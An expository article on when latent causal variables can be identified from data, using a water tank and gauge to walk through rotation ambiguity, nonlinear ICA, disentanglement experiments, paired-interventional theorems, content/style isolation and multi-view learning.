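# Identifiability of latent causal variables from paired interventional data

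## Hidden variables, interventions and what it means to recover them

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning and statistics that tries to recover hidden variables, and the causal relations among them, from the raw observations they produce, such as images. Single raw measurements seldom mean much. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) notes that intervening on one pixel of a photograph is rarely meaningful, whereas rotating the object or changing the background is a real change that affects many pixels at once. The field descends from factor analysis, which explains many measured features by a few unmeasured factors, and it inherits an old problem from that method: quite different hidden variables can produce exactly the same data. Much of the research is therefore about what extra information removes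 this ambiguity. Paired data, which show the same situation before and after a change, are among the strongest kinds.

Suppose a model has learned about a water tank from video. Each frame shows the water through a glass wall and, next to it, the dial of a gauge. The tank's operator sits in another room and sees only the dial. If the model represents the water level and the dial reading as separate variables, anyone who wants to know about the water needs the first. The level is the state, meaning what is true in the world, and the dial reading is the evidence, meaning what a given observer sees. On most days the two agree, so an operator who checks the model's answers against the dial will accept either variable. They differ when the gauge sticks, which is when it matters which variable the answer comes from. The same problem arises with a diamond in a vault and a camera pointed at it. Can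 anything in the data, other than a trustworthy label for the water level, identify the model's variable for the state?

### The tank as a causal model

The variable $z_1$ is the water level and $z_2$ is the dial reading, each shifted to have mean 0 and scaled to have variance 1. Both are latent variables, meaning that they affect the video but the data set doesn't list their values. The mixing function $g$ is the unknown map from latent variables to an observation. Here it maps the level and the reading to a frame, $x = g(z_1, z_2)$. Most of the theorems assume that $g$ is invertible, so that a frame determines the level and the reading. This is a strong assumption. If steam fogs the glass and hides the level, no method can recover the level from the frame.

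A structural causal model is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and its own independent noise. For the tank, let

$$z_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.8\,z_1 + 0.6\,\varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. The level has no cause inside the system, and the reading follows the level imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.8. The causal graph is a single arrow from $z_1$ to $z_2$. Larger models have the same form, with a function $f_i$ for each variable that need not be linear.

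An intervention is a change to the mechanism that sets one or more variables. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, distinguishes perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its former causes, from soft ones, which may alter the mechanism but keep some of the dependence. An engineer who unhooks the gauge from its float and spins the needle performs a perfect intervention on $z_2$, and the new reading is fresh noise, $\tilde z_2 = \tilde\varepsilon_2$. Fitting a stiffer spring would be a soft intervention, perhaps giving $\tilde z_2 = 0.4\,z_1 + 0.6\,\varepsilon_2$. Both interventions leave the equation for the level unchanged. This reflects a substantive assumption, which statisticians call the principle of independent mechanisms, that an intervention changes only its target's equation. Variables downstream of the target still change. If the engineer pumps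 water until the level reaches a new random value $\tilde z_1$, the gauge equation still holds and the reading becomes $0.8\,\tilde z_1 + 0.6\,\varepsilon_2$.

A counterfactual pair consists of two observations of one situation, before and after an intervention, with the noise held fixed for every variable not intervened on. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) describe how such a pair is generated in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*. The process draws the noise, solves the equations and renders the first observation $x$. It then picks at random which variables to intervene on, gives them new noise and new mechanisms, keeps the old noise for the rest, solves the equations again and renders $\tilde x$. The learner receives only $(x, \tilde x)$.

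With $\varepsilon_1 = 1$ and $\varepsilon_2 = -0.5$, the level is 1 and the dial shows $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. If the engineer pumps the level up to 2, the dial moves to $1.6 - 0.3 = 1.3$, and the gauge's error is $-0.3$ in both frames. If instead the engineer unhooks the gauge and the needle lands on $-1.2$, the level is still 1 in the second frame.

Unpaired interventional data from the same tank consist of two folders of frames, one from ordinary days and the other from days when the gauge hung loose. No frame in one folder is matched to a particular frame in the other.

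### What counts as recovery

Let $\theta$ stand for everything unknown about the system: the graph, the equations, the noise distributions, the interventions and the mixing function. Let $\theta^\star$ be the truth and $\Theta$ the class of candidates that an analyst is willing to consider. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, call $\theta^\star$ identifiable up to an equivalence relation $\sim$ if, for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$,

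$$p_\theta(x,\tilde x)=p_{\theta^\star}(x,\tilde x)\;\Longrightarrow\;\theta\sim\theta^\star .$$

In words, any candidate that produces the same distribution of data as the truth is equivalent to it. For data other than pairs, one replaces the joint distribution with whatever distribution the learner can sample. The definition assumes unlimited samples, so a particular training run may still fail to recover what the data could determine. Identifiability also depends on the class $\Theta$. A narrow class makes it easier to prove, but the guarantee no longer holds if the truth lies outside the class. Ni gives a version for a single target, such as a graph or one causal effect, which is identified if it is the same in all models in the class that fit the data. In the tank example, the target might be just $z_1$.

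The relation $\sim$ determines how much of the true model can be recovered. In the table, $z$ denotes the true variables and $\hat z$ the learned ones.

| Grade | Relation between learned and true variables | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise | $\hat z_j = \psi_j(z_{\pi(j)})$, with $\pi$ a reordering and each $\psi_j$ invertible | One learned variable is the level on some scale, the other is the reading |
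| Block | $\hat z_B = \Psi(z_B)$ for a group $B$, with $\Psi$ invertible | If the state also includes the water's temperature and colour, one group of learned variables holds all three in scrambled form and excludes the reading |
| Linear mixture | $\hat z = Az + b$, with $A$ an invertible matrix | Each learned variable may be a weighted sum of level and reading |
| None | $\hat z = m(z)$ for an arbitrary invertible $m$ | Learned variables may blend level and reading in any way |

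The ranking reflects how useful each grade is for telling state from evidence, and is not a strict logical order. A linear mixture leaves only a matrix and a shift undetermined, which is far less freedom than arbitrary scrambling inside a block. But it can blend the level with the reading in every learned variable, whereas block recovery keeps them separate if they are in different blocks. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) cites a block result by von Kügelgen and colleagues, who had proved that counterfactual pairs from imperfect interventions identify the variables that stay the same across the pair because they are not effects of the changed ones. The level is such a variable when the engineer tampers with the gauge.

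Even after elementwise recovery, somebody still has to find out which learned variable is the level, and whether it rises or falls as the level rises. Moran and Aragam separate identifiability from interpretability for a similar reason. Principal component analysis, for example, returns well-defined components that often have no clear meaning. Matching a recovered variable to a concept usually takes auxiliary information such as labels or metadata.

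### Why observation alone fails

Leave the gauge unhooked, so that level and reading are two independent standard Gaussians, and let the camera run for as long as anyone likes. The joint density is proportional to $\exp(-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2)$. It depends only on the distance from the origin and looks the same from every angle. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

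Each new variable has variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again two independent standard Gaussians. A rival model could use them as its latent variables, with a mixing function that first rotates back and then applies $g$. It produces the same distribution of frames as the true model, so the two models assign equal likelihood to any given data set, and no amount of data can distinguish them. In the rival model, the first latent variable is an equal blend of state and evidence.

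The same step takes one line of algebra in factor analysis. Moran and Aragam write $x = Bz + \varepsilon = (BP)(P^\top z) + \varepsilon$ for any rotation matrix $P$, where $z$ and $P^\top z$ are both standard Gaussian.

Once the gauge is reconnected, the direction of causation becomes ambiguous. The equations $z_2 = \eta_2$ and $z_1 = 0.8\,z_2 + 0.6\,\eta_1$, with independent standard Gaussian noise, give the same joint distribution as the original ones. But in these equations the gauge reading affects the water level, so turning the needle by hand would raise the water. Ni considers a chain of three Gaussian variables, $X \to Y \to W$, with non-zero coefficients $b$ and $c$. Two other graphs fit the same distribution. The effect of $X$ on $W$ is $bc$ in the chain and zero in both alternatives.

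In linear models, identifiability fails largely because the variables are Gaussian. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that non-Gaussian variables make both the factors and the direction of effect identifiable. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees moves its corners, so the data reveal the original axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this property by searching for statistically independent coordinates, and it recovers independent non-Gaussian variables from linear mixtures up to order and scale.

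Cameras, however, are not linear, and non-Gaussianity does not help when the mixing function can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that without limits on the space of mixing functions there are always infinitely many solutions, and they constructed parameterised families of them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) shows that for any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, one can construct a function of both that is independent of $x_1$. If independence were the only test, any observed variable could therefore be taken for a hidden component. For continuous variables, the conditional distribution function is one such function. Let $h(x_1,x_2)$ be the probability that the second variable falls below $x_2$ when the first equals $x_1$. Whatever the value of $x_1$, $h$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent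 of $x_1$.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a sharper form of the result for disentanglement, the aim of giving each factor of variation its own coordinate. For two or more independent latent variables $z$ with a density, their theorem establishes an infinite family of invertible maps $f$ that leave the distribution of $z$ unchanged, while every output coordinate depends on every input coordinate almost everywhere. This is possible even on the square, despite its corners. Converting each uniform coordinate into a standard Gaussian, rotating by 45 degrees and converting back maps the square onto itself and keeps its density uniform, but each new coordinate mixes both old ones. A method given only $x$ cannot distinguish a model with latent variables $z$ from one with latent variables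 $f(z)$, so its answer must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. More data would not help, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses. In supervised learning, by contrast, even a nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best achievable accuracy as the data grow.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but real scenes have structure that a neural network's architecture or training objective might happen to suit. Locatello and colleagues tested this possibility on a large scale in the same 2018 paper. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few random variables and reconstructs the image from them. They trained each variant at six regularisation strengths, on seven image data sets and with 50 random seeds, producing more than 12,000 models, all with the same architecture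 and ten latent dimensions. They then scored how well each model had disentangled the true factors, using six metrics that rely on knowing those factors.

The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases a good run with a bad setting beat a bad run with a good one. This would matter less if one could spot the good runs, but quantities available without ground truth, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the scores. The researchers also tried carrying over the setting that had scored best elsewhere and compared it with a model picked at random:

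| Where the transferred setting had to work | Trials in which it matched or beat a random pick |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same metric, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different metric | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same metric | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different metric | 54.9% |

The result in the last row is close to chance, and that row most resembles the situation of a user with new data and no labels. The images were toy-like, and the team fixed the range of settings in advance, so they may have missed better ones. I would not use the percentages to judge today's networks.

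The study changed how the field states its aims. Moran and Aragam describe a shift from defining disentanglement as independence to defining it as identification. Results in practice still depend on choices that the identifiability theorems leave open. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, combined causal constraints with several training tasks on the CausalVerse benchmark and found that how well a constraint works depends strongly on the task used with it.

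### What pairs add and what they lack

Judea Pearl arranges causal knowledge on a ladder with three rungs. For a dial that measures water level, observational data show which readings occur with which levels. Interventional data show how the readings are distributed when someone sets the level. Counterfactual knowledge concerns what the dial would have shown in a particular case if the water had been higher but the friction at that moment had been the same. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) sorts identifiability results by these rungs and places the work of Brehmer and colleagues on the counterfactual rung. It adds that before-and-after observations of individual instances carry much more information than interventional distributions alone.

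To see the difference, consider a second gauge whose error changes sign whenever the level is below average, so that the noise term is $+0.6\,\varepsilon_2$ above the average and $-0.6\,\varepsilon_2$ below it. Because the noise is symmetric, the reading at any given level has the same distribution as with the original gauge. The two gauges therefore agree on all observational data and on unpaired data from every perfect intervention. If we pump the level from 1 down to $-1$ with $\varepsilon_2 = -0.5$ throughout, both gauges start at 0.5, but the original ends at $-0.8 - 0.3 = -1.1$ and the second at $-0.8 + 0.3 = -0.5$. Brehmer and colleagues make the general point that redefining the variables of a causal model can preserve its observational and interventional distributions but change its counterfactual distribution.

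Pairs also remove the rotation ambiguity. Suppose each intervention on the loose gauge redraws either the level or the reading from the same standard Gaussian as before. The frames after the interventions then have exactly the same distribution as the frames before them, so unpaired folders add no information. Within a pair, only the level or only the reading changes, and either change moves both rotated coordinates, $u_1$ and $u_2$. An analyst who assumes that each intervention affects a single variable can therefore rule out the rotated model. Brehmer and colleagues proved a much more general theorem for unknown causal graphs and nonlinear mixing functions, provided the data include perfect interventions on each individual variable.

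The weak point is the assumption that the noise stays the same across each pair. No one can observe the same moment both with and without an intervention, and Brehmer and colleagues claim only that their setting may approximate video of an outside agent acting on a system. In the tank example, the friction in the gauge must not change between the two frames, and any ripples or reflections that affect the picture must either stay the same or be treated as latent variables.

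Pairs also come without a label for the intervention. Li and colleagues, in their paper on abstractions, compare paired and unpaired methods and find that each is more demanding in one respect. Paired methods require the joint distribution of $x$ and $\tilde x$, while unpaired methods usually require only the separate distributions. Unpaired methods require knowing which frames come from the same type of intervention, but not which variable that type affects. A learner with pairs has before-and-after frames in which sometimes the pump ran and sometimes the needle moved, with no record of which. A pair in which the reading changed and the level did not would reveal its target, but only to a learner that already has level and reading as separate variables.

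The kind of data available depends mostly on the subject. Li and colleagues consider unpaired methods more practical in biology, where the experimental settings are known. A typical example is Perturb-Seq, which combines gene editing with single-cell sequencing. It yields one table of unperturbed cells and another for each targeted gene, with no matching between individual cells. They consider paired methods better suited to recordings of systems that change over time, and to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from logged behaviour, because a random intervention may occur at any time step.

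## Pairs of observations that share some hidden factors

Pairs of frames rule out the rotated model of the loose gauge. For example, when (level, reading) goes from $(1,2)$ to $(3,2)$ between two frames, only the level changes, but the rotated coordinate $u_1$ rises from 2.12 to 3.54 and $u_2$ falls from 0.71 to $-0.71$. A learner needs to know only that the two frames share one factor, not which one, to discard the rotated model.

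The argument also works for nonlinear blends. Let $m(z_1,z_2)$ be a learned coordinate that keeps its value in every pair in which only the level changes. If $m$ depended on the level anywhere, its value would change within some of those pairs, so $m$ is a function of the reading alone. Several theorems build on this step, with different assumptions about how the factors depend on each other and what changes within a pair. These differences matter once the gauge is reconnected.

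### Independent factors, some of which change

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, studied pairs of images generated from $d$ independent factors. The mixing function renders the first image from $z_1,\dots,z_d$. For the second image, a random set $S$ of $d-k$ factors keeps its values, the other $k$ factors take fresh values from the same distributions, and the same function renders the result. The learner knows $k$ but not which factors changed in any pair.

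The theorem requires continuous distributions and a mixing function that is smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse (a diffeomorphism). It also requires enough variety in what the pairs share. If $S$ and $S'$ are the shared sets of two independent pairs, then

$$P(S\cap S'=\{i\})>0\quad\text{for every factor } i.$$

Under these conditions, if a model of the same form reproduces the distribution of pairs, its latent variables are the true factors, except that they may be in a different order and each may be transformed by its own invertible function.

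The proof compares the true factors with those of a rival model that fits the data equally well. It first considers only the pairs with one particular shared set $S$. The rival model must also have a set $T$ of $d-k$ coordinates that agree within each of these pairs. Since the factors outside $S$ take fresh values, a coordinate in $T$ that depended on any of them would sometimes differ between the two images. The coordinates in $T$ are therefore functions of only the factors in $S$.

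The shared set can also vary from pair to pair. If pairs that share $S_1$ and pairs that share $S_2$ had the same $T$, its $d-k$ coordinates would depend only on the factors in $S_1\cap S_2$, which are too few for that many coordinates. Each shared set therefore has its own $T$, and a coordinate in both $T_1$ and $T_2$ depends only on factors in both $S_1$ and $S_2$. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ have only factor $i$ in common, that coordinate is a function of $z_i$ alone. For example, if the tank has a third factor, the colour of the water, and one factor changes per pair, then some pairs share level and reading, and others share level and colour. A coordinate that stays fixed in both kinds of pair can depend only on the level.

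The condition on overlaps is stricter than the paper's motivation suggests. Two sets of size $d-k$ can overlap in a single factor only if $2(d-k)-1\le d$, so $k$ must be at least $(d-1)/2$. In a scene with ten factors, at least five would have to change in every pair, although the paper is about scenes in which few factors change. The condition looks easy to relax, because the argument is not limited to two shared sets. If one factor changes at a time, the $d-1$ shared sets that contain factor $i$ have only that factor in common, and a coordinate that stays fixed in all those pairs must be a function of $z_i$.

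The learner cannot separate factors that always change together. If the pump only adds warm red water, temperature and colour change in the same pairs. Every shared set then contains both or neither, so no overlap between these sets separates them. At best, the learner recovers the two as a block.

The independence assumption also excludes a working gauge, because pumping in water changes the gauge's reading as well as the level. Suppose that in some pairs the engineer pumps the level to a fresh random value, and in others jolts the gauge so that it draws a fresh error $\varepsilon_2$. The theorem then applies to the noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, which are independent and change one at a time. Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the level itself, since the level has no cause inside the system. A learner built on this theorem would therefore return the level and the gauge's error, but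 not the gauge's reading. If the level in turn depended on a valve, the learner would return the valve setting and the part of the level that the valve doesn't explain, instead of the level itself.

#### From the theorem to an algorithm

In practice the learner does not know $k$, so Locatello and colleagues estimate it for each pair with a modified variational autoencoder. The encoder maps each image to a Gaussian distribution for every latent coordinate. Let $\delta_i$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two images' distributions for coordinate $i$, which measures how much they differ. The algorithm sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest $\delta_i$ and treats every coordinate below it as shared. With divergences of 4.0, 0.1 and 0.3, the threshold is 2.05 and the last two coordinates count as shared. The algorithm replaces the two images' distributions for the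 shared coordinates with their average, so that each encodes the same value for both images, and then reconstructs both images.

The threshold gives the correct $k$ if the encoder is already disentangled, but there is no proof that training produces such an encoder. It also relies on at least one factor staying the same within the pair. If all the factors changed, the algorithm would still average at least one coordinate, unless all divergences were equal.

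The 2020 experiments covered five image data sets, including one of real pictures of a robot arm. The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. They generated the pairs from known factors as the theorem describes, redrawing at least one factor and at most all but one. Models trained on pairs were consistently better disentangled, and they remained competitive even when the researchers used the true factors to pick the best single-image models. The earlier study had found no way to identify a good run without labels, but with pairs the researchers could select one using only the reconstruction loss.

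Disentanglement improved as fewer factors changed per pair. Labelling the changed factor helped when it was the only one. When other factors had changed too, the incomplete labels made an older method, which assumes they are complete, perform worse than the adaptive method did without labels. An engineer's log could cause the same problem if it recorded "pump on" but not that somebody had also knocked the gauge.

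The team also tested whether classifiers trained on the paired models' representations would stay accurate when the test data differed from the training data. For example, a classifier might be trained to recognise shapes using only red objects, then tested on objects of every other colour. Accuracy was lower than on an ordinary test set but well above that of a classifier that ignores the image, and it tended to be higher when the representations were better disentangled.

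### Dependent factors under fixed shifts

Real factors are seldom independent. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, allow any continuous distribution over the latent variables with full support, including one in which level and reading are correlated. In exchange they assume more about the changes. There is a fixed list of unknown shifts $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$, and every scene $z$ comes with a shifted version $z+\delta_k$ for each of them. The learner trains an encoder $f$ and at the same time guesses the shifts, so that

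$$f(\tilde x_k)=f(x)+\delta'_k .$$

A scene with true coordinates $z$ has learned coordinates $a(z)$, so the equation becomes $a(z+\delta)=a(z)+\delta'$. Differentiating both sides shows that $a$ has the same derivative at $z$ and $z+\delta$, for every $z$. If the shifts point in $d$ independent directions and some regularity conditions hold, the derivative is constant, so the learned variables are a linear mixture of the true ones, $\hat z=Az+c$.

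Without the regularity conditions, a learned coordinate could satisfy the equation and still depend on both the level and the needle's reading. For example, if the level and the needle each shift by exactly 1, then $\hat z_1=z_1+0.1\sin(2\pi z_2)$ satisfies the equation, because the sine term has the same value before and after the needle shifts. The theorem excludes such solutions by a condition on the learned function. In training, one has to hope that the network learns a smoother function, or apply shifts of several sizes.

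The theorem gets from a linear mixture to separate variables by assuming that each shift changes one variable and restricting the learner's guesses in the same way. Substituting $\hat z=Az+c$ gives $A\delta=\delta'$. The pair from $(1,2)$ to $(3,2)$ has $\delta=(2,0)$, so $\delta'$ is twice the first column of $A$. Since $\delta'$ can have only one non-zero entry, so can that column. The same holds for every column, so $A$ can only reorder and rescale the variables. The restriction rules out the rotated model, which would require $\delta'=(1.41,-1.41)$ for this pair.

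When shifts move several variables at once, the theorem guarantees that the groups of variables that move together can be separated from each other, but the variables within each group remain linearly mixed. It assumes the learner knows which shifts act on the same group. Overlapping groups can remove the remaining mixture, as Ahuja and colleagues show with two balls on a table. Moving the first ball along both axes gives $\hat z_{1x}=a_1z_{1x}+a_2z_{1y}+a_3$. Moving both balls horizontally together gives $\hat z_{1x}=b_1z_{1x}+b_2z_{2x}+b_3$. Both equations hold for all positions, so $a_2=b_2=0$, and $\hat z_{1x}$ depends only on the first ball's horizontal position. The theorem for independent factors uses overlaps in a similar way.

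In simulations that applied all $d$ single-variable shifts to every scene, the learned variables had a mean correlation of 0.99 with their true counterparts for 6, 10 and 20 variables. With only one random shift per scene, the score for 20 variables fell to 0.88 for Gaussian and 0.82 for uniform variables. The team also rendered pictures of two to four balls, each picture with one shift. Moving one coordinate of one ball at a time gave scores of 0.994, 0.981 and 0.975. When each shift moved two coordinates, scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 with one block of coordinates per latent dimension, and from 0.86 to 0.93 when the blocks covered every possible pair of coordinates. The balls' positions were independent, so only the simulations tested the method on dependent variables.

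The correlated gauge is still a problem, but for a different reason. The theorem allows level and reading to depend on each other, but a shift of the level must not carry over to the reading. Ahuja and colleagues handle this by considering only the moments just before and just after a perturbation. If an agent pushes a ball to the edge of a table, the second picture must be taken before the ball falls. For the tank, it must be taken after the water has risen but before the needle responds. If the needle has responded, raising the level by 1 gives the shift $(1,0.8)$, and a learner limited to single-variable guesses again returns the level and the gauge's error. The method also requires a known number of latent variables, and similar scenes must together receive the full list of shifts.

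### An unchanged block that causes the changing one

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, gave up on separating individual variables and could then allow arbitrary dependence, including causal dependence. They split the latent variables into two blocks. The content $c$ is the same in both observations of every pair, and the style $s$ may change. Content may cause style, as in

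$$c=f_c(u_c),\qquad s=f_s(c,u_s),$$

with independent noise terms $u_c$ and $u_s$. Style must not cause content, or a change of style would alter the content too. A working gauge fits this description if the pairs come from tampering with it. The level is the content, and the reading is the style.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues study self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabelled images. A common method makes two distorted versions of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring, and trains the network to represent both similarly. They treat the two versions as a pair with the same content.

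Training for similarity alone has a useless solution, since a network that maps every image to the same point matches every pair perfectly. The objective therefore also rewards variety. For $n_c$ content variables, the encoder $g$ maps each observation into the unit cube $(0,1)^{n_c}$ and minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H(g(x)).$$

The first term is the mismatch within pairs. $H$ is the differential entropy, which measures how spread out the outputs are. On the unit cube, it reaches its maximum of 0 when the outputs are uniformly distributed, so the objective can't fall below 0.

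Suppose the intervention in each pair cuts one latent variable off from its causes and replaces its value with an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. Let $\Phi$ be the standard Gaussian distribution function, which turns a standard Gaussian variable into a uniform one.

| Encoder output | Mismatch | Entropy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constant ½ | 0 | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ |
| $\Phi(z_1)/2$, the level squeezed into half the range | 0 | $-0.69$ | 0.69 |
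| $\Phi(z_2)$, the reading | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| $\Phi(z_1)$, the level | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The level is the only variable that makes both terms optimal, but its advantage over the reading shrinks as the change gets smaller. If the engineer moves the needle by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, the mismatch for the reading drops to roughly 0.001. The theorem would still hold, because it assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but a real training run could easily learn the reading instead.

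By the theorem, any smooth encoder that minimises the objective recovers the content as a block. This requires a diffeomorphic mixing function, a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere, and the correct value of $n_c$. Every style variable must also have a positive probability of changing, and the changed variables must be able to take any value near their current ones.

The proof first shows that the minimum of 0 is attainable. For several dependent content variables, it builds the required uniform outputs from conditional distribution functions, the same construction that produced false independent components with single observations. Any minimiser must therefore give both observations in every pair the same output. Suppose its output depended on some style variable $s_l$ at some point. By continuity, the output would rise or fall steadily along a short interval of $s_l$ around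 that point. With positive probability, a pair has its first value of $s_l$ in the upper half of the interval and its second in the lower half, with everything else close to the chosen point. The two outputs would then differ, which is a contradiction. So the output is a function of the content alone. Since it is also uniform in as many dimensions as the content has, a further result shows that this function must be invertible. The proof does not require content and style to be independent.

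Most networks are trained without computing the entropy directly. Contrastive learning pulls the two versions of an image together and pushes different images apart, which approximates the same objective when there are many images for comparison. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used it in a simulation with five content and five style variables, and measured the fraction of each block's variance that the learned representation could predict. For content, this was at least 0.98 in every setting. For style, it was 0.07 when style was independent of content and changed in every pair, but 0.80 when content caused style.

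The second number doesn't mean that the method failed. If the level causes the reading, anyone who knows the level can predict much of the reading. With a correlation of 0.8, even a representation that contains only the level would predict 64 per cent of the variance in the reading. Finding that a model's state variable predicts the evidence therefore does little to show that the variable encodes anything besides the state. Testing this requires holding the state fixed and checking whether the variable still responds to the evidence.

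#### Results on rendered objects

For a harder test, the team created Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images with seven classes of object and known hidden factors. The objects vary in position, rotation and hue, the spotlight in position and hue, and the background in hue. Some factors depend on others. For example, hares tend to match their surroundings in colour. The researchers made pairs either by changing chosen hidden factors and rendering the scene again or by distorting the finished image. They trained an encoder with eight output dimensions on each kind of pair, then tried to predict the true factors from its output. The table gives the share of variance explained for the continuous factors. For class, the team trained a linear classifier, and guessing would score about 0.14.

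| Difference within pairs | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden hues changed | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Hidden positions changed | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Hidden rotations changed | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Image recoloured | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
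| Image cropped to a small part | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cropped and recoloured | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

In the top three rows, the encoder mostly discards the factors that change within a pair. It loses background hue when the hues change and spotlight position when the positions change. Object hue scores 0.30 even in the first row, plausibly because class predicts part of it.

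The other half of the guarantee, that the encoder keeps everything that stays the same, did much worse. When only the hues change, rotation and object position belong to the content, but they scored only 0.30 and 0.59. When von Kügelgen and colleagues cropped the images, class scored no better than guessing, although cropping doesn't change an object's class, while background hue, which also stayed the same, scored 1.00. They attribute results of this kind to shortcuts. Image distortions add variation that the model of hidden factors doesn't contain, and an encoder may pick up easy regularities instead of class. Recolouring the images as well as cropping them removes the easy cue, and the encoder then recovers class. They report a similar trend, with caveats, on more than a million real images of a robot arm.

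These 2021 experiments used a small network and three random seeds per setting, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current models. But the same failure can occur with the tank. If the frames in each pair share both the water level and, say, the pattern of rivets on the wall, a network can score well on the rivets and neglect the water.

Not knowing the size of the content block causes a related problem. In the simulation, an encoder with fewer dimensions than the content learned a mixture of content variables, while one with more dimensions used the extra ones to encode style, because this raised the entropy. The tank has only one content variable, so an encoder with a second output dimension would tend to encode the reading again.

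### Two observers with different instruments

So far, both observations in a pair have come from the same camera. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, consider different instruments that observe the same situation at the same time, each registering only some of the latent variables. Their example is a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, each covering only part of the patient's condition.

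Let $S_k$ be the set of latent variables that affect view $k$. Each view has its own mixing function, $x_k=f_k(z_{S_k})$, which must be a diffeomorphism, and the latent variables may depend on one another causally. The variables shared by a group of views are the intersection of their sets. As before, the training objective requires the encoders' outputs to match and each output to have high entropy, but each view now has its own encoder. If the number of shared variables is known, each encoder recovers those variables as a block.

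Suppose one camera films the glass wall and the dial, and another films the glass wall from the far side together with a thermometer. The first view depends on the level and the dial reading, and the second on the level and the temperature, so they share only the level. If the encoders for the two views produce outputs that agree with each other and stay varied, both must encode the level, on some scale. This requires no interventions or labeled frames.

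The choice of observers determines which variables the method isolates. If we pair the first camera with the operator's screen, which shows only the dial, the shared variable is the reading $z_2$. The method then isolates the evidence (the reading) but leaves the state (the level $z_1$) in the part that only the first camera sees. Even with $z_2$ identified, the first camera's encoder could use $z_1$ as its second coordinate, or $z_1+5z_2$, or any other function that together with $z_2$ determines the frame. We can't choose among these by requiring the observers to agree, because the operator's screen doesn't show the level. Yao and colleagues note that unshared variables are still identifiable if they are independent of the other latent variables. This would help with a loose gauge, since $z_1+5z_2$ is correlated with $z_2$ and $z_1$ isn't. With a working gauge, requiring independence would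 wrongly rule out $z_1$, because the level is itself correlated with the reading.

The requirement of an invertible mixing function is also easy to violate. It fails, for example, if the second observer can't see the glass and has only another gauge with its own error. That gauge's reading is a single number that depends on two latent variables, the level and the gauge's error, so it can't determine both. The two gauges' readings are correlated because both depend on the level, but no non-constant function of one reading exactly matches a function of the other. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that both observers have an exact view of what they share, and here each has only a noisy measurement of it.

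With more than two observers, different groups share different variables. Yao and colleagues give an example with six latent variables and four views:

| View | Latent variables it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Views 1 and 2 share variables 1, 2, 3 and 5. Adding view 3 narrows the shared block to variables 1, 2 and 3, and all four views share only variables 1 and 2. No choice of views separates these two, because every view that depends on variable 1 also depends on variable 2. The same is true of factors that always change together.

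If every group of views had its own encoders, the number of networks would grow exponentially with the number of views. A second theorem shows that one encoder per view is enough. For each group of views, the method learns a selector, a list of zeros and ones that picks out the coordinates on which the group should agree. Among all solutions with perfect agreement, it takes the one whose selectors pick the most coordinates. In the thermometer example, each encoder has two coordinates. Selecting both would require the reading and the temperature to match, which they don't, so the selectors pick only one. The method no longer requires the size of the shared block as an input, but it still requires the number of variables each view depends on.

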